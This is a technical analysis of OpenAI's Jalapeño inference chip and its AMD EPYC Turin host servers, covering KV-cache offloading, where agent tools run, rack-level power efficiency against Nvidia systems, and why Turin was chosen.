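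The gigakernel doesn't speed up tokenizing. If tokenizing 8,000 tokens took 20 milliseconds, it would account for about a tenth of the non-decode time in the fastest DeepSeek R1 response.

### Moving idle conversations to host memory

While the user reads the answer about the lease, the conversation's KV cache takes up HBM that other users need. Deleting the cache would mean repeating the prefill, so the system instead offloads the cache to host memory and fetches it when the user comes back.

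OpenAI has not published how it uses host memory. It has said that the KV cache stays local to the chips, but that statement is about the step from prefill to decode and doesn't cover what happens to the cache when a conversation is idle.

Offloading saves time if fetching the cache is faster than recomputing it. *When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU* (2026) gives a formula for each time. For *n* tokens, recomputing takes *n*/*R* seconds, where *R* is the number of tokens the system can prefill per second. Fetching takes *n* × *s*/*B* seconds plus a small fixed delay, where *s* is the size of the cache per token and *B* is the speed of the connection. Without the fixed delay, fetching is faster whenever *B* is greater than *s* × *R*, regardless of the conversation's length.

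For GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the same paper gives a cache of 48.4 KB per token and a prefill speed of 52,200 tokens a second on one server with Nvidia B300 GPUs. The break-even speed is therefore about 2.5 GB/s. One full-width PCIe link to a Jalapeño chip would carry about 25 times that.

Some models need far more memory. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values per token. Each key or value contains 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, the total is 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 516 KB per token. The table compares the two models for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. The third row assumes that each of the eight chips in a tray fetches an eighth of the cache over its own link.

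| | GLM-5.3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache | 4.8 GB | 52 GB |
| Fetching it over one link (63 GB/s) | 0.08 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Fetching it over eight links | 0.01 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Recomputing it | 1.9 seconds | at least 3 seconds |
| Conversations that fit in 1.5 TB of host memory | about 340 | about 30 |

Fetching is much faster than recomputing for both models. The recomputing time for GLM-5.3 is calculated from the measured speed on B300 GPUs. The time for Llama is a lower limit, because it assumes that eight Jalapeño chips run at their peak eight-bit speed and leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with all earlier ones.

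Offloading the cache to host memory helps less with short conversations and with models that do little arithmetic per token. *EfficientAgent* (2026) reports that fetching a token's cache from host memory took 0.86 microseconds per GPU on a system with eight of Nvidia's H20s, a GPU with relatively little computing power. Recomputing it would have taken at least 5.6 microseconds. Eight Jalapeño chips have about 23 times the peak arithmetic speed, if they use eight-bit numbers and the H20s use 16-bit ones. By the same calculation, they could recompute the token in about 0.24 microseconds, which is faster than fetching it. Recomputing would take longer in practice, because real systems run well below their peak speed and attention adds work as a conversation gets longer. Still, a fast chip on an ordinary PCIe link gains less from offloading than a slow one, and it gains mainly on long conversations.

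Fetching the cache also has to finish before decode begins, as *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) points out for Nvidia's B200. If Jalapeño instead read the 4.8 GB cache across one link for each token, every read would take 77 milliseconds, compared with 1.43 for a whole step in the DeepSeek R1 test. If the user's new question is short, the chip can spend most of its wait for the cache idle. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives the example of a 32-token question about a 65,000-token document on Llama 3.1 405B. Fetching the cache takes about 500 milliseconds, while an H100 could process the question in about 13. A good scheduler would give the accelerator other work in the meantime.

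How long a conversation stays idle also matters, because moving a large cache out and back would be pointless for a pause of a few milliseconds. *Idleness is Relative* (2026) examined records of coding agents and found pauses ranging from milliseconds, when an agent read a file, to minutes, when it waited for a person. According to the same paper, a typical H100 server has about 1.6 times as much host memory as HBM. A Jalapeño tray probably has slightly less host memory than HBM, which suggests that OpenAI did not design the system around large-scale offloading.

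Host memory has another advantage over a cache elsewhere in the data centre, because software can easily keep a remote cache from using the network's full speed. In the GLM-5.3 tests, a single instance of Valkey, a program that stores data in memory for other machines, delivered at most 1.71 GB/s. That was below the break-even speed, so recomputing the cache was faster than fetching it. However, a local cache helps only if the user's next question goes to the host that holds it. Shan and colleagues note that OpenAI's published benchmark has only one question and answer per conversation, so it tests neither this routing nor offloading.

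### Running agents' tools is a separate job

An agent is a model that repeatedly uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and reads the results before continuing. The tools run on CPUs and can take longer than the model. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) timed five kinds of agent on two systems, one with a 64-core Intel Xeon CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU, and the other with Nvidia's 72-core Grace CPU and a faster H200 GPU.

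The share of time spent on tools varied widely with the task. Searching a 115 GB collection of documents took 81% to 83% of the total time on the Intel system and up to 89% on the system with the faster GPU. For an agent that wrote and ran code, tools took 25% or 38% of the time on the Intel system, depending on the test, and up to 65% on the other system. An agent that sent mathematical questions to an outside service spent most of its time on the model on both systems. With a faster accelerator, the CPU's work takes up a larger share of the total time, and by that logic Jalapeño would increase that share further.

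Jalapeño doesn't necessarily need faster hosts, because a large operator can run the agents' tools on other servers. Raj and colleagues ran the tools and the model on the same machine, and *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) did the same on a small local system. Agents usually run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage if something goes wrong, and the sandbox doesn't need to be near the accelerator. Sending a command across a data centre takes perhaps a millisecond, while compiling a program can take minutes.

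Operators have good reasons to run sandboxes on separate machines from the accelerator hosts. An agent might run something like the compression program that cut vLLM's output by almost three quarters in Siavashi and colleagues' test. Sandboxes also contain code that a model has written or downloaded, which an operator would not want on the machine that controls eight accelerators. A host rack also has far fewer CPUs than a rack built for sandboxes. Nvidia sells a sandbox rack with 256 Vera processors and says it can run more than 22,500 sandboxes, or about one per core. A Jalapeño host rack has 32 processors, so it would have only 6,144 cores even with the largest Turin model.

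OpenAI has not said where its agents' tools run. If they run on separate servers, choosing a CPU for those servers is a separate decision from choosing Turin for Jalapeño. Agents would still add to the host's work, because each tool result starts a new turn, and programs like vLLM tokenize the whole conversation again on every turn.

### What Jalapeño needs from its host

The studies suggest that an ordinary GPU server needs enough CPU cores and that those cores should be fast. The gigakernel makes single-core speed less important because the CPU no longer has to launch each step. A faster core would still tokenize a prompt sooner, but tokenization happens once per turn rather than once per token.

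Adding host cores helps only up to a point, which most Turin processors easily reach. Chung and colleagues see a risk of slowdown below four to eight cores per GPU, and Siavashi and colleagues cite an Nvidia guideline of at least six. At six cores per chip, the eight chips in an ASIC tray would need 48 cores, or 24 from each of the two Turins. Jalapeño could need fewer because the host launches less, or more because a faster chip handles more requests, which leaves the host more text to tokenize.

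Connections and memory are therefore the more demanding requirements. The host needs enough PCIe lanes to give every chip a fast link, and enough memory for whatever OpenAI chooses to keep there. It also has to be reliable, because eight accelerators stop if it fails, and its drivers and management software have to work from the day the racks arrive. An unusually fast CPU would help little with any of this.

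## How much power do the hosts take, and does it change Jalapeño's efficiency lead?

The host rack takes about 31 kW of the 161 kW that a Jalapeño rack pair draws, or 19%. OpenAI's headline efficiency results leave out the power used by hosts, switches and cooling. Counting whole racks reduces Jalapeño's efficiency lead over Nvidia's Blackwell systems at peak throughput from 1.5–1.9 times to roughly 1.1–1.6 times. Its lead in response time stays the same, because response time doesn't depend on how power is counted.

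### What OpenAI measured

In August 2026, OpenAI published InferenceX results for three open models, all with requests the same size as the lease example. ServeTheHome reported that OpenAI compared Jalapeño with the best results other accelerators had reached by July. Those came from two versions of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the GB200 and GB300, which Nvidia sells in 72-GPU racks called NVL72.

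| | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia system | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 |
| Peak tokens per second per kW, Jalapeño | 85,448 | 19,641 | 18,195 |
| Peak tokens per second per kW, Nvidia | 44,960 | 11,781 | 11,862 |
| Jalapeño's lead in throughput | 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| Shortest complete response, Jalapeño | 1.03 s | 1.65 s | 1.56 s |
| Shortest complete response, Nvidia | 1.80 s | 5.99 s | 5.31 s |
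| Jalapeño's lead in latency | 1.7 times | 3.6 times | 3.4 times |

The throughput figures are for "mixed" tokens, which appear to be prompt and answer tokens combined. If so, the lease request would count as about 9,000 tokens.

No system reaches its peak throughput and its shortest response time at the same setting, because larger batches produce more tokens per kilowatt but make each user wait longer.

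This trade-off explains OpenAI's most dramatic number, a 104-fold lead in throughput on DeepSeek R1. The lead was measured at the GB300's fastest setting, 169 tokens per second for each user, where the Nvidia system produced 118 mixed tokens per second per kilowatt. That is about what eight GPUs would produce if they answered one request at a time. Jalapeño could serve many users at that speed, so the ratio compares a busy system with a nearly empty one. The result matters to a company that wants to sell very fast answers, but it is much less relevant to ordinary bulk work.

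OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Shan and colleagues visited the lab but did not run the full suite themselves. They confirmed that Jalapeño scored as well as Nvidia's chips on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. This check is useful because a chip can gain speed by calculating less precisely and giving worse answers.

To compare efficiency, OpenAI divided each system's throughput by the power rating of its accelerator packages: 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying the results by those ratings gives throughput per package, which is 11% higher for Jalapeño than for the GB200 on GPT-OSS. But the GB300's throughput per package is 20% higher than Jalapeño's on DeepSeek R1 and 30% higher on Kimi K2.5. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* says there is some cherry-picking in comparing throughput per kilowatt rather than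 per chip, and notes that OpenAI published no GB300 result for GPT-OSS.

Performance per kilowatt is still a better measure for OpenAI than performance per package, because power limits its data centres. It can make up for slower packages by adding more, as long as each uses little enough power. But the power limit applies to everything in the building, including the hosts.

### Counting the racks

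Shan and colleagues put the ASIC rack at 130 kW and the host rack at 31 kW in production, with 50 kW provisioned. Provisioned power is what the operator reserves for a rack so it never runs short. It limits how many racks fit into a data centre, while the power drawn determines the electricity bill.

With 128 accelerators in a rack pair, the hosts draw about 240 watts per accelerator. The whole system draws about 1.26 kW per accelerator, 1.8 times the package rating. If the hosts drew their full provisioned power, the system total would rise to 1.41 kW per accelerator, and the hosts would account for 28% of it.

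The host rack's 31 kW works out at 1.9 kW per tray. AMD rates the most power-hungry Turin models at 500 watts, so two of them would account for about half. The 24 memory modules might add 250 watts, and the rest would have to come from network cards, drives, fans and power-supply losses. A tray with two small Turins would be unlikely to draw that much. OpenAI therefore probably chose large or very fast models, with more capacity than the six cores per accelerator that would suit an ordinary GPU server.

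The ASIC rack's 128 packages draw about 90 kW at their full rating, which leaves 40 kW for switches, optical parts, cooling and power losses. These overheads take about 320 watts per accelerator, more than the hosts do.

Nvidia's racks include their hosts. Lenovo lists 135 kW for its GB300 NVL72 rack, with peaks of up to 155 kW. Dividing 135 kW by 72 GPUs gives 1.88 kW each, only 1.34 times the package rating. The rack's 36 Grace host processors are rated at 300 watts each, or 150 watts per GPU. The 150 watts covers only the processors, while the 240 watts per Jalapeño chip covers complete host machines, so the true gap between the hosts is smaller than 90 watts.

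Overheads make up a larger share of Jalapeño's total power partly because its package uses so little. A host that adds 240 watts raises the total by about a third for a 700-watt chip, but by only about a sixth for a 1,400-watt chip.

Counting the power of whole racks cuts Jalapeño's efficiency lead from 1.67 to 1.24 times on DeepSeek R1 and from 1.53 to 1.14 times on Kimi K2.5. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 NVL72 AI server* cites the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo's figure of 132 kW for a GB200 rack. Using that figure reduces the lead on GPT-OSS from 1.9 to 1.6 times.

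At peak throughput, a 9,000-token request to DeepSeek R1 would use about 820 joules on Jalapeño, including 160 for the hosts, and about 1,020 joules on the GB300. Based on the chips' package power ratings alone, the figures would be 460 joules for Jalapeño and 760 for the GB300.

The hosts cause less than half of the decline. Without Jalapeño's host rack and Nvidia's Grace processors in the comparison, Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 is 1.4 times, so the rest of the decline comes from switches, cooling and power losses. OpenAI would also see limited gains from a more efficient host, since cutting the host rack's power by a tenth would make the whole system only about 2% more efficient.

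The power used by hosts and switches can also reduce the benefit of a more efficient accelerator. Shan and colleagues expect the second version of the silicon to deliver about 25% more performance per watt than the first. If the new chip produces 25% more tokens at the same power, the whole system's performance per watt also rises by 25%. If it produces the same number of tokens at 560 watts instead of 700, the system's performance per watt rises by only 12%, because the hosts and switches use as much power as before.

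### Why OpenAI's all-in figures give a different answer

OpenAI also compared the chips by "all-in utility power", which covers everything the data centre needs, including cooling. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* gives the figures as 1.18 kW for each Jalapeño chip and 2.55 kW for each GB300. The article says that using these figures narrows the efficiency gaps, but with the same throughput they would widen them, because the GB300's all-in power is 2.16 times Jalapeño's, while its package rating is exactly twice Jalapeño's.

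Both numbers seem to favour Jalapeño. The 1.18 kW is less than the 1.26 kW from the rack figures, even though utility power should also include cooling outside the racks. The 2.55 kW is a fifth more than the 2.12 kW in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a figure that also includes the host CPU, network cards and a share of the cooling.

| Power counted | Per Jalapeño chip | Per GB300 GPU | Lead on DeepSeek R1 | Lead on Kimi K2.5 |
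|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package ratings | 0.70 kW | 1.40 kW | 1.67 | 1.53 |
| Racks, with hosts at 31 kW and the GB300 at 135 kW | 1.26 kW | 1.88 kW | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| Racks, with hosts at 50 kW and the GB300 at 155 kW | 1.41 kW | 2.15 kW | 1.28 | 1.17 |
| OpenAI's all-in figures | 1.18 kW | 2.55 kW | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| OpenAI's figure for Jalapeño, SemiAnalysis' for the GB300 | 1.18 kW | 2.12 kW | 1.50 | 1.38 |

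Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI based the 1.18 kW on measured power. OpenAI says Jalapeño drew no more than 550 watts in sustained use on the tested workloads. Using 550 watts instead of 700 lowers the rack total to about 1.11 kW per accelerator, which leaves some room for cooling. A figure based on measured power would be a reasonable estimate of what Jalapeño uses, but a fair comparison would then need measured power for the GB300 too.

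The two rack-based rows give the most conservative estimates. Their main weakness is that Shan and colleagues don't say whether the ASIC rack's 130 kW is typical or maximum power. If it is the maximum, the 1.24 figure understates Jalapeño's lead. Leaving out cooling outside the racks should matter less, because it cancels out of the ratio if it adds the same percentage to both systems' power.

Shan and colleagues also compared the systems per megawatt of all-in utility power and found a larger lead than the rack figures show. On GPT-OSS, they put Jalapeño's throughput per megawatt at nearly double the GB200's best, almost the same as the 1.9-fold lead OpenAI gets by package rating. Their comparison uses OpenAI's results, so it is not independent evidence for the larger lead.

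### Speculative decoding could help both sides

OpenAI's headline comparisons use single-token prediction, in which the large model produces one token per pass. Nvidia's systems can already use multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding. ServeTheHome reported that when OpenAI compared Jalapeño with a GB300 using multi-token prediction on DeepSeek R1, while Jalapeño still used single-token prediction, Jalapeño's lead fell to 1.5 times in peak throughput per kilowatt and 2.2 times in latency. The throughput comparison is again based on package power, and counting whole racks would reduce that lead to about 1.1 times.

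That figure is probably the best guide to how a Jalapeño system as of August compares with a well-tuned GB300 for bulk work. Jalapeño should improve once it also has speculative decoding. OpenAI expects the technique to make responses three to five times faster at the same efficiency, and Shan and colleagues expect a similar reduction in cost per token.

Gains that large are unlikely at peak throughput. The GB300's results imply that multi-token prediction shortened its fastest response by about 40% but raised its peak throughput by only about 10%. Decode leaves plenty of arithmetic capacity free for checking proposed tokens when there are few users, but a full batch leaves much less, and every rejected token wastes some of it.

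### Rubin is the closer rival

Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair". Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses HBM4, as Jalapeño does, and Nvidia finished designing it a month before OpenAI finished designing Jalapeño. In August, the first Rubin systems were starting to reach customers, while OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño.

Shan and colleagues still found that Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt than Rubin on DeepSeek R1, even though only Rubin used speculative decoding. The two were almost level in tokens per dollar. The Rubin results came from tests of a pre-production rack by CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia hardware. It reported that Rubin had up to ten times the GB200's throughput per megawatt.

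The tenfold figure depends on GB200 software from 2025. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) replaced that baseline with results from July 2026, though they had not verified CoreWeave's side of the comparison. With the newer baseline, Rubin delivered nearly twice the GB300's output per megawatt at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times at 200.

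These ratios make a Jalapeño lead over Rubin doubtful for slow, high-volume work. If Rubin is nearly twice as efficient as a GB300 for that work, and Jalapeño is 1.1 times as efficient as a GB300 by rack power or 1.5 times by package rating, Rubin is more efficient than Jalapeño. This is only a rough check because the peaks and speeds in the two comparisons don't match exactly.

Another result is less favourable to Rubin. On MLPerf, an industry benchmark with a different workload, NVIDIA lists 1.18 million tokens per second for 72 Rubin GPUs running DeepSeek R1 and 2.71 million for 288 GB300s. Each Rubin GPU is therefore 1.75 times as fast as a GB300. But by Shan and colleagues' figures, a Rubin package has two compute dies rated at 900 to 1,150 watts each, so Rubin produces only about 1.1 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second per watt of package power as the GB300.

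The case for Jalapeño is stronger at high speeds. It produced 700 tokens per second for a single user on DeepSeek R1 without speculative decoding. Ibarra and colleagues report Rubin's throughput at speeds up to 350 tokens per second per user, with speculative decoding, and neither Blackwell system reached that speed in their data. A different estimate of host power would hardly affect this speed advantage.

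### Agents would put more work on the hosts

The single-turn test that OpenAI used leaves out much of the host's job. Shan and colleagues prefer AgentX, a newer SemiAnalysis benchmark with long, multi-turn conversations, and warn that software tuned for the single-turn test may do worse on AgentX. They also note that Nvidia and AMD have published AgentX results for larger and newer models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño's advantage grew on OpenAI's own frontier models, but has given no figures.

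Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* has since reported AgentX results for Rubin of up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro, though SemiAnalysis' review is still pending. The 30-fold figure probably comes from a speed that the GB300 can barely reach, as with OpenAI's 104-fold lead. Nvidia also says its power-management software lets operators fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget, which would narrow the gap between provisioned and actual power.

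Jalapeño had no comparable public result by late September. At that time, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* site listed pages for Nvidia's and AMD's chips and an article on Rubin running agents, but its only entry on Jalapeño was the August article.

Agents could shift the power balance either way. The extra tokenizing and cache transfers would make the hosts draw more power. If the hosts used their full 50 kW while the GB300 rack stayed at 135 kW, Jalapeño's throughput lead in the August tests would drop to 1.1 times on DeepSeek R1 and almost nothing on Kimi K2.5. But each cache a host returns saves the accelerators a prefill, and in long conversations this could save more energy than the host uses.

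## Why did OpenAI choose EPYC Turin?

The evidence mostly supports the reasons Richard Ho gave. Turin has more than enough speed, memory and PCIe lanes for Jalapeño, many companies have run AMD's EPYC processors for years, and a newer host would have gained OpenAI little. These reasons explain why OpenAI wanted a proven server processor, but not why it preferred AMD over Intel, whose processors would probably also have worked.

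### What Turin is

AMD (2024) launched Turin on 10 October 2024, 13 months before OpenAI finished the Jalapeño design. Turin processors have 8 to 192 cores and run at up to 5 GHz. AMD's data sheet lists 27 models, all with 12 memory channels and up to 6 TB of memory per processor. A server with one Turin has 128 PCIe 5.0 lanes for devices, and one with two has up to 160. Four models work only in single-processor servers, which leaves 23 that could go into a Jalapeño host tray.

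OpenAI hasn't said which Turin model it uses. The obvious candidate is the 64-core 9575F, which AMD sells as a host for accelerators. The "F" marks versions with higher clock speeds, and a faster core shortens any step that software can't divide among several cores. In AMD's tests, servers with eight GPUs and two 9575Fs handled up to 20% more inference requests than servers with two 64-core Intel Xeon 8592+ processors. A Jalapeño host tray also has two processors for eight accelerators.

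The table shows what some of the models would mean for Jalapeño, using AMD's launch prices for orders of 1,000. A buyer of OpenAI's size would negotiate its own prices.

| Turin model | Cores | Top speed | Power rating | Launch price | Cores per Jalapeño chip | CPU cost per Jalapeño chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9335 | 32 | 4.4 GHz | 210 W | $3,178 | 8 | $795 |
| 9375F | 32 | 4.8 GHz | 320 W | $5,306 | 8 | $1,327 |
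| 9575F | 64 | 5.0 GHz | 400 W | $11,791 | 16 | $2,948 |
| 9755 | 128 | 4.1 GHz | 500 W | $12,984 | 32 | $3,246 |
| 9965 | 192 | 3.7 GHz | 500 W | $14,813 | 48 | $3,703 |

The host rack's power draw suggests one of the last three but doesn't show which one, because two 9575Fs together are rated at only 200 watts less than two of the larger processors.

AMD tested its two-processor Turin servers with 1.5 TB of memory in total, as 24 modules of 64 GB. That makes 1.5 TB an ordinary amount for a machine with two Turins, so it is more likely that the 1.5 TB of host memory is the total for a tray rather than the amount for a single CPU.

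### Is it fast enough?

According to Sina, Ho's first reason was that Turin already meets all of Jalapeño's needs. The guideline of six cores per accelerator would require 24 cores in each of a tray's two CPUs, and 19 of the 23 eligible models have at least that many. If OpenAI chose the 9575F, there are 16 CPU cores for each Jalapeño chip.

Turin also matches Jalapeño's fifth-generation PCIe link to its host. A host with sixth-generation PCIe would have to slow down to the chip's speed. Each processor has up to 614 GB/s of memory bandwidth, more than twice what the links to the accelerators can carry.

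A Jalapeño host looks modest only in memory capacity. Its 1.5 TB is probably slightly less than the memory on the accelerators it serves, but a tray with two Turins could hold 12 TB. If 1.5 TB turns out to be too little for storing idle conversations, OpenAI can install larger memory modules without changing the processor.

The published figures support Ho's claim, but they don't yet include a test on long, multi-turn conversations, which put the most load on the host.

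### What partners' experience is worth

Ho's second reason was that OpenAI's partners know the platform, which includes more than the processor. In a white paper promoting Turin's successor, AMD (2026) lists the requirements for a mature platform, including validated firmware, operating system support, tests with many kinds of memory and devices, remote management, and long use under real workloads. AMD has an interest in the argument, but the list describes the work fairly.

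EPYC servers already host eight GPUs with even more memory than Jalapeño, so server makers have fixed the startup problems that devices this large can cause. When a host tray powers on, its firmware tests the memory, negotiates a speed with each PCIe device, and gives each device a range of addresses through which the CPU can reach it. These ranges come in powers of two, so if OpenAI makes all 216 GiB of a chip's HBM visible to the host, each chip needs a range of 256 GiB, and eight need 2 TiB. Firmware that hasn't been tested with such large devices may fail to start, or may start with one chip missing.

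Once the machine is running, it needs drivers that can report a PCIe error without crashing the system. It also needs a management controller, a small separate computer on the board that lets staff restart the machine and update its firmware even when the main processor has frozen. An operator with years of failure records can estimate how many spare processors and memory modules to keep on site, and can notice when a new batch is failing more often than usual.

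EPYC has a long record, as AMD released the first generation in 2017. Meta has deployed millions of EPYC processors, according to Channel Post MEA's *AMD and Meta Expanded Their Partnership to Deploy 6 Gigawatts*. When AMD launched Turin, it counted more than 350 server designs and 950 types of cloud machine based on EPYC. It now counts more than 450 designs and 1,600 cloud machine types. Those totals cover several generations, so they are evidence for the EPYC family more than for Turin in particular.

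Turin also uses SP5, the same socket as the previous EPYC generation, so server makers could adapt their existing boards. Cisco, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Supermicro all supported it at launch. OpenAI's engineers could therefore have bought an ordinary Turin server and started writing host software long before the first Jalapeño chip existed.

Oxide designs its own servers, which makes it a closer parallel to OpenAI than companies that buy standard machines. It wanted to replace the usual firmware with its own software and needed a processor maker that would help. It chose AMD in 2019, built its first server on an earlier EPYC, and now builds one on Turin, which it calls outstanding. Oxide sells these servers, so some praise is expected, but its return to AMD for a second design suggests that a small team can build custom hardware around EPYC.

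It isn't clear which partners Ho meant. The most likely are Celestica, which worked with OpenAI on the system design, and the cloud companies that will run the racks. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI is working with cloud companies and will gather reliability data with data-centre partners until January. The partners' staff would have to learn Jalapeño whichever host processor OpenAI chose, but with Turin they don't have to learn a new host processor too.

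The host tray is a custom design with eight external cables that an ordinary server doesn't have. Experience with Turin reduces the number of things that can go wrong, but Celestica and OpenAI still have to prove for themselves that the board, cables and cooling work.

### Tracing a fault when one side is new

If a Jalapeño chip sometimes disappears from its host, the fault could be in the chip, its driver, the cable, or the host's processor or firmware. All of these faults produce the same error message.

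If new accelerators cause 20 such faults in a rack's first month and well-tested hosts cause one (invented but plausible numbers), an engineer who checks the accelerators first will be right 20 times out of 21. If the hosts are also new and cause 20 faults, the engineer will be right only half the time.

The number of combinations to test grows too. Four versions of the chip's software and one stable version of the host's firmware make four combinations, while four versions of each make 16. Intermittent faults make each test slow. A machine that fails every two days on average has about a 3% chance of running for a week without failing, so a useful test has to last roughly a week. Testing four combinations on one machine would take a month, and testing 16 would take almost four months. More machines would shorten this, but few chips are available early in a project.

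A known host also makes swapping parts a more reliable test. If an engineer plugs a familiar network card or GPU into the suspect port and it works for a week on a processor with no history of such faults, the problem is probably in Jalapeño or its cable. With a new host, the same result might only mean that the host has a fault that appears with some devices and not others.

All this mattered more because the schedule was short. ServeTheHome reported that OpenAI's timeline has Codex running on the chip in early 2026. Shan and colleagues write that by late August the team had spent only three months testing actual silicon, which would mean testing began around May. By either account, the engineers had only months, while also writing all the accelerator's software from scratch.

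### Did OpenAI avoid risk everywhere else?

Ho's third reason was that the team wanted to reduce risk and deploy quickly while staying aggressive on performance and cost. Outside the accelerator's own design, OpenAI was cautious in some choices but not in memory or networking. Jalapeño is one of the first chips to use HBM4, ahead of Google's and Amazon's established AI chips. Its network connects up to 2,048 accelerators, far more than most current models need, and probably uses optical circuit switches.

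OpenAI also used established technology elsewhere in the system. Jalapeño connects to its host through PCIe 5.0, although a sixth generation exists. TSMC makes Jalapeño's main die with a 3-nanometre process, while Venice, Turin's successor, already uses a 2-nanometre one. The copper backplane resembles the one in Nvidia's racks. Shan and colleagues called OpenAI's design decisions "pragmatic" more than a month before Roach reported Ho using the same word for the host.

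OpenAI took risks where the gains in speed or efficiency could be large. HBM4 determines how fast the chip can write an answer, and the network determines how many chips can work on one. The host offers much less, since even a 10% cut in its rack's power would improve the whole system's efficiency by only about 2%. If a Jalapeño system runs for four years, a one-month delay loses about 2% of its lifetime output. A more efficient host would therefore have brought no net gain if it took a month longer to get working, and a clear loss if it took three months longer.

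### Intel's Xeon 6

Of the alternatives to Turin, Ho's reasons count least against Intel's Xeon 6. It is an x86 processor, so it runs the same software, and Intel's partners have even longer experience with Xeon than AMD's have with EPYC. Intel sells some versions with many small, efficient cores and others with fewer but faster ones. The 128-core 6980P, which has the most cores of the faster kind, went on sale about two weeks before Turin. Like Turin, it has 12 memory channels. It also has 96 PCIe 5.0 lanes, so two of them provide 192 lanes, 32 more than two Turins. Nvidia uses a Xeon 6 as the host in one of its eight-GPU systems.

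AMD's published advantage as a host is weak evidence about Xeon 6, because the test used the Xeon 8592+, which is from the previous generation. Results for Venice allow a rough comparison. According to EconoTimes' *AMD Makes Zen 6 EPYC Chips Available as Cloud Services Advance* (2026), AMD claims that two of its top Venice processors deliver up to 2.2 times the throughput of two Xeon 6980Ps. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 EPYC ‘Venice’ deep dive and benchmarking* found the same Venice model up to 93% faster than the top Turin. Dividing 2.2 by 1.93 puts the top Turin about 14% ahead of the 6980P. The two figures come from different benchmarks, and both measure all the cores working at once, which a Jalapeño host seldom needs.

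A lead of that size wouldn't decide the choice of a host processor. Price, delivery dates or a particular partner's habits could have, as could OpenAI's wider dealings with AMD, which also sells it GPUs. OpenAI has not explained why it passed over Intel, and the interviewers were interested in Nvidia. Ho's reported reasons show only that an established x86 processor was the sensible choice, and Turin was one of two such processors.

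### Why not wait for Venice?

AMD presented Venice, the sixth EPYC generation, in July 2026 and made it generally available on 10 November. Gibson (2026), in *AMD showcases 6th Gen AMD EPYC processors*, reported that all the leading server makers were shipping systems with it. These systems use the larger Venice models, which fit the SP7 socket. The full range won't ship until 2027, according to Amir (2026), in *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*.

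Venice was too late for Jalapeño's first hosts. OpenAI finished the chip's design a year before Venice servers went on general sale. Favoured customers could get early samples, and AMD reported in July that Meta was validating Venice machines in its labs. But with samples, OpenAI would have been testing Jalapeño in a host that was also unfinished.

Venice's specifications are a large step up from Turin's. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026) reports that it has up to 256 cores and 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and is the first server processor with PCIe 6.0. ServerNews' *AMD EPYC Venice 9006* (2026) reports a 20% gain in work per clock cycle. AMD also sells high-frequency versions as hosts for accelerators.

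Little of this would help the current Jalapeño. The chip can't use PCIe 6.0, and more cores would help only if the host were short of them, which it probably isn't. A core that does 20% more work per cycle would cut a 20-millisecond tokenizing step to about 17 milliseconds, which would shorten OpenAI's fastest DeepSeek R1 response by 0.2%.

Venice might even fit less well in one respect, because its SP7 models have 96 PCIe lanes each, according to xpu.pub, against Turin's 128. A host tray with full-width links needs about 160 lanes, and two SP7 processors have at most 192 before subtracting any that connect them to each other. A smaller Venice, for the SP8 socket, has 128 lanes but only eight memory channels. Both sockets are new, so a Venice host tray would need a new board. AMD concedes that the platform is new but argues that existing software and experience leave fewer unknowns, an argument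 that favours Turin even more.

OpenAI does want Venice for other work. Its head of CPU and storage capacity planning, Rafael Dietrich, said at the November launch that more cores let researchers split dataset preparation into more parallel jobs, as long as each job has enough memory. OpenAI also expects to start using AMD's Helios racks, which have Venice hosts, in the fourth quarter of 2026. It should therefore have some experience running Venice by the time Jalapeño production grows in 2027, which would make a later switch less risky than an early one.

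### What Turin costs OpenAI

The first drawback is Turin's age. Shan and colleagues expect most of Jalapeño's output near the end of 2027, when Turin will be three years old. If OpenAI still uses Turin then, it will be installing many hosts that are a generation behind. PCIe 5.0 is no disadvantage today, but it would limit a future accelerator with a faster link. Fetching the 4.8 GB cache of a long GLM-5.3 conversation takes 0.08 seconds over one PCIe 5.0 link, and would take about half that over PCIe 6.0.

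Power use depends more on which Turin model OpenAI chose than on the choice of Turin itself. Two 9335s together are rated 580 watts lower than two 500-watt models, which adds up to 9.3 kW over 16 trays, or almost 6% of what a rack pair draws. The smaller processors would still give each accelerator eight cores. If OpenAI did buy large processors, it is spending more money and electricity on spare capacity, perhaps because it expects agents to need more from the host.

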